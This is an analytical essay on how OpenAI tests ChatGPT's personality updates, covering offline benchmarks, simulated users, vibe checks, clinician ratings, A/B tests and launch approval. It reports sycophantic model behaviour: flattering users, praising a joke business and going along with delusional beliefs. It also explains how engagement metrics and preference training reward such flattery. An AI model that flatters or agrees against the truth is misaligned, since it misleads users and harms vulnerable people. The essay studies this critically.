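Suppose a model gives a bad reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. Testers then build an evaluation from 400 conversations where it failed and 100 that went well. If the model repeats its mistakes, it fails 80% of the evaluation, although it fails in only 0.1% of everyday conversations.

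OpenAI described the test conversations as closer to a "worst case". They are typically very long, and the earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. For example, the assistant in the transcript might have already agreed that the neighbors are sending coded messages. To pass, the model has to contradict what looks like its own earlier opinion. This is harder than answering the same person for the first time, because language models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text.

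Building a test from old failures also favors new models, because the set contains many mistakes that older models made and few that only the new model would make. This is a reason to expect a bigger improvement on the test than in real use. It can't explain the whole jump between August and October, because the August version still failed most of the mental health cases when OpenAI retested it. OpenAI estimated that, overall, the October update made responses that fall short of its desired behavior 65–80% less common. On the two tests, policy violations fell by 95% and 90%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the overall estimate may also count milder faults.

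### One model with two scores

The November card gave new scores for the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant. Its emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.688, and its mental health score fell from 0.273 to 0.251. Since the model was the same, something in the measurement had changed, such as the conversations, the grader or the policy. OpenAI had said in October that the new tests might evolve, but it didn't explain these differences.

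Comparing scores from different cards can therefore badly misstate the size of an improvement. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 on emotional reliance in the November card. That is 0.438 above the August version's score in the October card, but only 0.257 above that version's score in the November card. The smaller figure is the fair one because it compares results on the same test. The November card also included the October version, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on both tests.

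OpenAI now gives a similar warning itself, telling readers of the August 2026 card generally not to treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change.

### Simulated users in the 2026 cards

By May 2026, OpenAI had removed mental health and emotional reliance from its main table of fixed conversations. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported them alongside self-harm, using a different kind of test.

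In the older tests, the model adds one reply to a finished transcript, and the grader judges only that reply. In the new ones, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so the conversation can go differently each time, and the grader checks every reply the model gives. OpenAI designed these simulated users to be realistic but adversarial. The new tests are still offline because no real person takes part. OpenAI hoped the new tests would reveal problems that appear only in long conversations, which is how emotional reliance is likely to develop.

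The May card covered four Instant models, and the August card retested two of them alongside newer versions.

| Model | Card | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | May 2026 | 0.818 | 0.976 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | May 2026 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | May 2026 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
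| GPT-5.3 Instant | August 2026 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | August 2026 | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | August 2026 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | August 2026 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August 2026 | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | August 2026 | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

The comparison problem also affects the two models that appear in both cards. On self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 Instant in May and slightly lower in August. Both scores also fell by more than 0.07 between the two cards, though neither model necessarily got worse.

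Most of the mental health scores are so close to 1 that the test can hardly distinguish between good models. It can still identify a model that is clearly worse, as GPT-5.1 Instant was.

GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though OpenAI found the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two updates then raised the score to 0.989. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the updated model for paying users and scored 0.961, close to GPT-5.5 Instant's original score. OpenAI considered Sol largely comparable with the June version on this test, so the decline may be noise. If it is real, gains from updating one model may not carry over to the next.

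Sol's self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop that meant the share of replies breaking the policy had tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI said it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in its experiments with live users, and that it would investigate the disparity. It ran the offline tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and without ChatGPT's extra safeguards. The missing safeguards might explain part of the gap. The gap might also arise partly because such conversations are rare, so a small live experiment can easily miss a change.

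Small differences in these scores can matter because the tests count individual replies, not whole conversations. Violations can affect a larger share of conversations than of replies. Suppose a conversation has 20 replies from ChatGPT, each with the same independent chance of breaking the policy. With a score of 0.989, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.989²⁰, or about 20%. With 0.961, it is about 55%. OpenAI hasn't published the length of its simulated conversations, and bad replies probably cluster in a few of them, so the true shares are likely to be lower.

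In August 2026, OpenAI also began publishing separate tests for users under 18, for whom its emotional reliance policy is stricter. Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance in these tests and Luna scored 0.927, compared with 0.937 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found no significant difference.

OpenAI kept using simulated users to test the GPT-6 family. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three subjects. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which became ChatGPT's default models in October, showed no statistically significant change from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI then added another test, MentalHealthBench, which has its own section in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update of those two models.

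### What happened to the sycophancy score

OpenAI has not kept up its sycophancy figures in the same way. The two addenda of late 2025, the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the August 2026 card and the GPT-6 Astra card have no section on sycophancy, and none of them follows the GPT-5 figures with new ones.

OpenAI still presents candor as a selling point. When it announced the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, it promised "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn’t be useful". It reported that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts, but gave no figure for how often the model agrees when it shouldn't.

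OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy internally. It sometimes retires a test because recent models all score too well on it, and it gave that reason in the GPT-6 Astra card for dropping two tests of hidden malicious instructions. It has not said this about sycophancy tests in these cards.

The newer tests are only a partial substitute, as the examples from April 2025 show. The mental health test was made for cases like the message about radio signals in the walls, and would probably have caught ChatGPT's reply. But ChatGPT also praised a joke business and flattered Josh Whiton about his IQ, and neither exchange showed any sign of psychosis or dependence, so replies like those could pass all three tests with simulated users.

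In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz criticized the equivalent tests for GPT-5.5, which is a larger model than GPT-5.5 Instant. He saw no improvement in the scores and objected that the tests checked only whether the model had violated a policy. This is a serious limitation for personality updates, because a model could become a little more agreeable with every update without ever violating the policy.

### What OpenAI hasn't published about the tests

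The scores would be easier to interpret if OpenAI described the tests more fully. Willison found "vanishingly little detail" about what OpenAI tests with its main set of difficult conversations, in a blog post named after the card it discusses, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. OpenAI published category names such as "extremism" and "emotional reliance", and its October addendum gave one sentence to each of the two newest categories, which Willison called "the ChatGPT Psychosis benchmarks".

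OpenAI has since explained the idea behind the simulated users, but the May and August 2026 cards don't include a sample conversation, the graders' instructions or the number of conversations in each category. Readers can sometimes estimate that number from the scores. For example, all six extremism scores in the August card match whole numbers of passes out of 53. If the set is that small, a single conversation changes the score by almost 0.02, which is as large as many of the differences between models.

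OpenAI has good reasons to keep these test sets private, since they draw on real users' conversations and a published test can end up in the next model's training data. It could still publish its grading prompts for sycophancy, as it did in the GPT-5 system card with the exact prompts for one of its factuality tests. It could also add a few invented conversations as examples, without exposing users' chats or the real test set.

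## Expert testing, or "vibe checks"

OpenAI relies partly on people to notice when a model becomes a little too agreeable without breaking any policy. It described its vibe checks as "a kind of human sanity check" for faults that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss.

The testers are model designers, who also help create the behavior they test. OpenAI's *Model Designer*, an undated job advertisement online in September 2026, describes a small team that works with researchers to predict and design how models behave. The designers also look for ways to collect better training data. OpenAI wants applicants with "exceptional taste", strong writing skills and enough technical intuition to learn how changes in the data affect the model.

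### What testers can notice

Testers can follow up on odd behavior that OpenAI didn't anticipate when it wrote its fixed tests. If the model praises a weak business plan, for example, a tester can propose a worse one. Testers can also describe a quarrel from one person's side, then from the other's in a new chat. A model that agrees with whoever is typing will contradict itself, though each answer might look reasonable alone.

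Testers can also use ChatGPT as a whole product. In OpenAI's podcast episode *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1* (2025), product manager Laurentia Romaniuk said users had found GPT-5 less warm than its predecessor partly because of the model's own style, but also because ChatGPT was passing it too little of the earlier conversation. If a user mentioned having a bad day, that information could be missing from what the model received ten turns later.

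ChatGPT also switched automatically between a chat model and a reasoning model, which had different styles. In Romaniuk's example, a user who has been talking about a bad day mentions a cancer diagnosis, and ChatGPT switches to the reasoning model, whose answer is suddenly clinical. Testing either model alone could easily miss this change, but a person having the whole conversation would probably notice it immediately. OpenAI learned about the coldness from users after launch, so its testers had either missed it or not persuaded the company to fix it first.

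A tester's own reaction can be useful evidence too. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice mode. According to Khaleej Times, the testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and, when testing ended, told it "I'll miss you." The voice mode led to OpenAI's first study of ChatGPT's emotional effects, which it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month.

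Voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may use it more. The testers' reactions had pointed to a real problem, attachment to the chatbot, but it took a much larger study to show that the voice wasn't the main issue.

### The limits of a few people's taste

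OpenAI acknowledges that vibe checks depend on "judgment and taste". Two good testers may disagree about whether a reply is kind or cloying. The company hasn't published a rating scale, a minimum number of testers or a level of concern that would stop a launch.

It isn't clear what the testers should aim for, either. According to *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*, an interview summary in the newsletter The AI Corner, Altman had heard no satisfying answer to how ChatGPT's personality should be set. He had asked clinical psychologists and people from spiritual traditions to write different "instruction manuals" for the chatbot.

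Taste can also be too restrictive. Romaniuk gave the example of em dashes, which many people dislike in ChatGPT's writing. If OpenAI trained the model never to use them, a user who wanted one couldn't get it. She said no single personality could suit 800 million users, which is a problem for any small group choosing the default.

The number of testers limits what they can find. Suppose 14 people, roughly the size of the old Model Behavior team, each hold 20 conversations with a candidate model, or 280 in total. They will almost certainly see a fault that appears in one conversation in ten, but they have only about a 24% chance (1 − 0.999²⁸⁰) of seeing one that appears in one in 1,000. At ChatGPT's scale, a fault that rare could still affect a great many people.

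Some of the most serious cases are rarer still. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, so testers would have to write about 10,000 typical messages to expect one. They can pretend to be a user in distress, but only if they have already thought of the problem, and then they lose some of their advantage over a fixed test.

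Model designers also know the Spec thoroughly and spend their working days with chatbots, so they may be slow to notice what would mislead a lonely teenager or a first-time user. They may also be judging their own work, since The New York Times credited the Model Behavior team with helping to turn ChatGPT from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. Still, the team's doubts about HH show that its members could object when the warmth went too far.

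### What became of the testers

The merger into Post Training in 2025 also separated the team from its founder, Joanne Jang. PrometheusRoot's *Joanne Jang*, an online profile, lists her next role as head of OpenAI Labs, which researches new ways for people to interact with AI. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* lists her among those who had left OpenAI by July 2026. Max Schwarzer, who led post-training when the testers joined it, also left, moving to rival Anthropic in March, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026).

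OpenAI also lost Andrea Vallone, who had led its research on how models should respond to emotional dependence and mental distress. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported that she would leave at the end of 2025, and The Decoder later reported that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team.

By late summer 2026, OpenAI was advertising personality work in at least four teams. An older copy of its *Model Designer* advertisement on the jobs site Mediabistro places the role in the Model Behavior team. The newer version uses almost the same words but calls the team Core Models.

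Part of the old name is still used elsewhere. OpenAI's job listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertises a role on a "Personality & Model Behavior" team within post-training. That team studies emotional intelligence and how to tailor ChatGPT to each user. The Model Experience team, also in post-training, shapes the default character.

The fourth team works on agents, which carry out tasks for users. In *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, OpenAI asks applicants to turn "qualitative judgments about model behavior" into evaluations, graders and training changes. This could help with the problem the testers had in April 2025, when they had no score to support their complaint. It won't replace the testers, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can write a test for it.

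These advertisements don't show who now runs the vibe check before a launch or whether that person can hold a model back. Job advertisements are a poor guide to internal procedure, and the undated ones may overlap or be out of date. Still, it was easier to tell in early 2025 who was responsible for raising objections to ChatGPT's tone.

### Clinicians as graders

OpenAI has used more structured expert judgment for conversations about mental health. It employed a full-time psychiatrist from March 2025, according to Gizmodo. For the October 3, 2025 update, it drew on a network of outside physicians and psychologists. The network had more than 90 physicians across 30 countries in early September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October, OpenAI said it included nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practiced in 60 countries.

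More than 170 of them helped with the research behind the update. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts or analyzed the model's answers, some rated the safety of answers from different models, and others gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to good and bad responses, and had outside experts review its definitions.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the April 2025 message about radio signals. A frightened user says aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The updated model takes his fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It suggests ways to calm down and asks whether he could talk to a professional or a trusted friend.

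Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new model with older ones. OpenAI published the following reductions against GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Sample size | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

These are large improvements, but the new model still gave roughly half to three fifths as many undesired responses as GPT-4o on these difficult conversations. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so a 39% reduction could mean a drop from 50% of responses to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. OpenAI also didn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response. Knowing this could have influenced their ratings.

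The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. On the automated tests, policy violations fell by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. Those reductions look larger than the ones the clinicians found, but because the baselines differ, this doesn't show that the clinicians were stricter than the automated graders.

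#### How often the clinicians agreed

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable in 71–77% of cases. OpenAI called this level of reliability "fair". Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and a common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If clinicians rated half the responses undesired, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they rated only 20% undesired, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI didn't publish the figures needed to tell which range is closer to the actual kappa.

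The improvement can be real even if the clinicians disagree. Suppose each clinician mislabels 14% of responses at random. Two of them would then agree about 76% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. If the true rate of bad responses fell from 40% to 20%, they would measure a fall from 42.8% to 28.4%, a reduction of 34% instead of 50%. Random mistakes therefore make a real improvement look smaller. A bias shared by all the clinicians could distort the result in either direction.

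Some of the disagreement probably arises because there is often more than one sensible way to answer a person in distress. If trained clinicians disagree on about a quarter of responses, model designers may well disagree at least as often about whether a joke is charming or a compliment is excessive. OpenAI has not published an agreement rate for its vibe checks.

Researchers outside OpenAI also found that GPT-5 had improved. Khaleej Times reported that in October 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier study found that GPT-5 did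 much better in simulated crises but still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

OpenAI now checks new models before release using tests it built with the clinicians. This makes their judgment a more regular part of the process than occasional consultation would.

In 2025, OpenAI also formed a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction. The company told The New York Times that it would ask the council how erotic conversations might affect users' well-being. That is advice on what ChatGPT should offer, not a review of a candidate model.

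### The missing alpha phase

The "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised in May 2025 could have corrected some of the weaknesses of vibe checks. Volunteers would have brought their own problems and habits to a new model, and they could have explained what bothered them, which users can't do by clicking thumbs-down.

They wouldn't be typical users either, since people who sign up to test software tend to be enthusiasts. That might have been an advantage for HH. The users in the A/B test liked the model, but The New York Times reported that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it and complained right away. Those are the people most likely to join an alpha test.

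There appears to be no public record of OpenAI running such a phase for a personality update. In September 2025, TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased AI features, reported that a list of "alpha models" had briefly appeared in ChatGPT. But the list seemed to have appeared by accident, and the models were for agents. Between late September and the end of October 2026, OpenAI's release notes announced betas of several features, including suggested messages in its coding tool Codex, but no opt-in test of a new personality.

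Some people got early access to GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. Platformer quoted one of them, Katie Parrott of the technology publication Every, who evaluated the model mainly as a work partner. Her feedback is useful, but this early access wasn't a trial that ordinary users could choose to join. OpenAI may also have run private tests. It promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so it hasn't clearly broken that promise, but it has given no public sign of keeping it.

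## A/B tests and user feedback

An A/B test reaches a random sample of ordinary users, whereas an alpha phase would attract enthusiasts. People in the test use ChatGPT as they normally would, and many may not notice that they have a new model.

### How the test works

OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and leaves everyone else on the current one. In a standard A/B test, software assigns people at random and keeps each person on the same version until the test ends. The two groups should contain similar shares of students, programmers and lonely people, and a school holiday or a big news story should affect both equally. If the groups differ in behavior by more than chance can explain, the model is the likely reason.

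OpenAI compares the current model with a candidate on thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Suppose users rate 20,000 replies from each model, and 75% of the ratings are thumbs-up for the current model and 78% for the candidate. If the ratings are independent, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, so the candidate clearly did better. But the result covers only the replies that users chose to rate.

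In a side-by-side comparison, ChatGPT shows a user two answers to the same message, and the user picks the better one. This is fairer than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because the same person judges both answers to the same question. But the comparison records only which answer the user preferred, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Usage data covers everyone in the test, including people who never rate anything, but it is harder to interpret than ratings. Someone who sends ten messages instead of three may be enjoying the conversation or may still be trying to get a usable answer.

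OpenAI hasn't published how many users its A/B tests include, how long they run or how large a gain counts as a success. An average can rise even when a minority of users dislike the change. Suppose a new tone makes nine in ten users 2 percentage points more likely to return the next day and the rest 10 points less likely. The average return rate still rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points.

OpenAI also trains models on the same kind of preferences. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons of answers millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the reporters that GPT-4o became popular largely because it was trained on which answers users preferred. They called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that OpenAI trained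 heavily this way showed little improvement on its internal tests of science and reasoning.

If OpenAI has trained a model to win comparisons, an A/B test is a weaker check on it, because winning another comparison mostly confirms that the training worked.

The LessWrong post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that A/B tests have had little influence on models so far because each yields only one bit of information per proposed update, which is whether to ship it. That is a fair point about the tests, but each head-to-head comparison used in training can also supply up to one bit, and ChatGPT collects millions of comparisons a day. A single bit can also matter a lot if it decides between HH and a less flattering model.

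### Why people prefer a model that serves them worse

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on personal conflicts. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that took their side, and others got one that expressed disapproval of what they had done.

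People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Across the three experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. An A/B test that measured only quality ratings and return visits would therefore have favored the sycophantic model without measuring the drop in users' willingness to repair their relationships.

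In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the reply as well as its content. Some participants read a warm, humanlike reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that warmth isn't what makes a personality update harmful, and that a cooler tone wouldn't fix a model that agrees too readily.

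The comparison model in these experiments openly disapproved of the user, so people may partly have been avoiding its disapproval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this by adding a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people talk briefly with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

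The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most talked about personal problems with one assigned chatbot every other day, while a control group used none. Compared with people assigned a neutral chatbot, those assigned a sycophantic one found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards, and their sense that it understood them grew faster. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

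That difference is small, and the sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others. Still, a longer A/B test that collected only ratings of each conversation wouldn't have caught the problem, because those ratings never became unfavorable to the sycophantic chatbot.

This pattern also appears in users' thumbs ratings of a competitor's chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions, looking for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a thumbs-up more often than average.

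Ratings fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and often regretted it, for example after sending a message it had drafted, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore reveal a mistake that the user discovers and reports in the same conversation, but they are unreliable for detecting a delusion the user still holds.

Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a better reply, and they acknowledged that some people may like to defer. Wanting agreement isn't always harmful. For example, someone who shares a birthday poem may only want encouragement.

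### Return rates as a measure of success

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, according to Nick Turley. It hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to count use by the hour, day, week and month. Turley told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by Khaleej Times, that this was controversial. He said researchers were used to judging a system by how impressive it was and asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, return rates were important enough to help HH win.

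OpenAI defended the practice in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), which says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But OpenAI also tracks how regularly people return, which it takes as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. It argues that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will want to keep subscribing.

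The return rate is a better measure than time spent, which would make a one-minute visit look like a failure even if the person got a good answer and came back the next day. A drop in returns can also be a sign that something has broken. According to the LessWrong post on A/B testing, OpenAI looks for regressions in its coding tool Codex by comparing hourly retention with other features of the product.

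But people also return out of habit or attachment, and OpenAI's study with MIT had already found the worst average outcomes among the heaviest users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, and the difference persisted two weeks after they started using AI again. They also met more people in person.

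Of the participants, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use, so this wasn't mainly a study of people who treat ChatGPT as a friend. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

The effect was modest, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Those who went without ChatGPT may also have lost useful help with their work, so they weren't necessarily better off overall. Still, the experiment shows that people can keep returning to a product that makes them somewhat lonelier, and each return would count as a success in an A/B test that measures return visits.

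A company can track whether users return to its chatbot and limit how the model brings them back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes experiments with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The researchers optimized the predicted chance that a user would return, but only together with signals of the user's welfare, which restrict how the model may raise that chance. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" but hasn't published a comparable restriction.

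Pressure to increase ChatGPT use has grown. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the newer, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red". According to Schechner and colleagues, this made it a high priority to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks.

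In his memo, Altman also called for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took this to mean that OpenAI would rely more on user feedback to boost engagement, even if its models became more sycophantic. The phrase could also mean filtering the feedback more carefully.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a problem. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* also presents user counts as proof of success, saying that daily and weekly users keep reaching all-time highs. A team that wants to reject a popular model has to justify going against user numbers that the whole company watches.

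### Measuring sycophancy in live conversations

OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that its A/B tests "didn’t have the right signals" to show how sycophantic HH was. For GPT-5, it added a measurement that doesn't depend on whether users like an answer. During early A/B tests, OpenAI took a random sample of ChatGPT's replies and estimated how many were sycophantic.

The GPT-5 system card reports preliminary results showing that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paid users. These reductions are close to the 64% found in the offline test.

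As with the clinicians' ratings, OpenAI published only the reductions, not the underlying rates, so it's unclear how many sycophantic replies remained. It also gave no sample sizes or margins of error, so the difference between free and paid users may be noise, or it may reflect the two groups using ChatGPT for different things.

With a measurement like this, OpenAI can see two effects of the same candidate, such as more users returning and more flattery. OpenAI has since reported live measurements of other behavior, including for GPT-5.1. These measurements work best for common faults, so they are less suited to some of the worst harms, which are rare.

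### Why rare harms escape small tests

After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", according to Khaleej Times. As an illustration, suppose a new personality would raise that rate to 0.20%, an increase of one third. The number of people an A/B test needs in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

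Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which limits false alarms when the models don't differ. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. This gives

n = 2.80² × [0.0015 × 0.9985 + 0.0020 × 0.9980] / 0.0005² ≈ 110,000

The test therefore needs about 110,000 independent observations in each group. By the same formula, a change in something common is much easier to detect.

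| Illustrative change | Old rate | New rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users return the next day | 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
| More users show heightened attachment | 0.15% | 0.20% | 110,000 |
| More users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.09% | 310,000 |

With 10,000 people in each group, OpenAI would probably detect the increase in returning users. But it would expect only 15 cases of heightened attachment with the old model and 20 with the new one. It would have about a 13% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so the new model would look like a success.

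OpenAI has more than enough users for a bigger test, since 110,000 people are about 0.01% of a billion. A bigger test exposes more people to a possibly harmful model, but far fewer than a launch would. In this example, the test would lead to about 55 extra cases of heightened attachment, while giving the model to a billion people would lead to about 500,000.

Finding the cases is harder, because a grader has to search the conversations and even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose the grader catches 80% of real cases but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The share of people it flags would then rise only from about 1.12% to 1.16%, and the test would need about 1.1 million people in each group, ten times as many as with a perfect grader.

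The calculation also assumes independent observations. Ten conversations with one attached user give OpenAI less information than one conversation with each of ten people, so it can't reach the required number just by counting more messages. Attachment may also take weeks to develop, in which case a test that ends after a few days would miss it however many people took part.

Ordinary feedback won't supply the missing information, because people who are becoming too attached can look like satisfied customers. They come back often and may press thumbs-up, which can raise the candidate update's score.

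### The promise to measure long-term satisfaction

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured "real-world usefulness over the long term".

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public account of how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, what it has found or how much weight it gives the results. OpenAI may be measuring it privately. It may also use return rates as its measure, since people unhappy with ChatGPT will often stop using it. That would be a weak way to keep the promise, because OpenAI already tracked return rates when it launched HH.

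Long-term satisfaction is hard to use in training. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. A thumbs-down immediately points to one reply, but if a user reports after a month that ChatGPT's career advice was bad, engineers still have to work out which of perhaps 200 replies was to blame.

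Frequent model changes are another problem for long tests. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May, August and October 2026, so a three-month test of any replaced model would have ended around the time its successor arrived, or later.

OpenAI could still learn from slower measurements. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected during a conversation may miss how people's judgments change later, and calls for methods that account for those changes. OpenAI could ask a sample of users a few weeks later whether they had followed ChatGPT's advice and were glad they had. It could also keep a small random group on an older model for several months, then survey them and users of the new model about their relationships and well-being. Even if the results came too late for the model being tested, they would show which early signals had predicted later satisfaction, and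 OpenAI could give those signals more weight when training the next model.

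## The decision to launch and what can block it

OpenAI launched HH because the company gave a good A/B result more weight than its testers' unease. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and to "formally consider" hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns". It also committed to blocking launches because of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

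A proxy measurement is an indirect one, such as an offline score used to estimate how people will fare after months of using a model. A tester's complaint that the model is fawning is a qualitative signal. Under this promise, the testers who thought HH felt off could have blocked its launch without quantitative evidence.

OpenAI admitted that it had reviewed general behavior less formally than the safety risks it already tracked. It now wanted to treat behavior problems as launch-blocking "like we do other safety risks".

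### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI didn't say how bad a problem has to be to block a launch. Every chatbot flatters someone sometimes, so whoever approves a model has to decide how much flattery is too much. The company gave no minimum score, maximum drop in score or number of worried testers that would be enough to stop a launch. It also didn't say whether to compare a candidate with the model it would replace or with an older one.

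If OpenAI only has to "formally consider" personality, it can discuss a problem and launch anyway. A commitment to block launches is firmer, but OpenAI also said it would weigh quantitative and qualitative signals together, so a very good A/B result could still outweigh a tester's objection, as it did in April.

OpenAI didn't say which person or committee approves a launch. If the executive responsible for ChatGPT's growth also approves the model's behavior, they have a reason to judge a doubtful result acceptable. OpenAI didn't say whether one executive has both roles, or where a tester could appeal.

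OpenAI didn't promise to publish a record of these approvals or of the launches it blocks. It may have stopped several bad updates since May 2025 without announcing it, so outsiders can't judge the rule by counting known cases.

### The written thresholds for other risks

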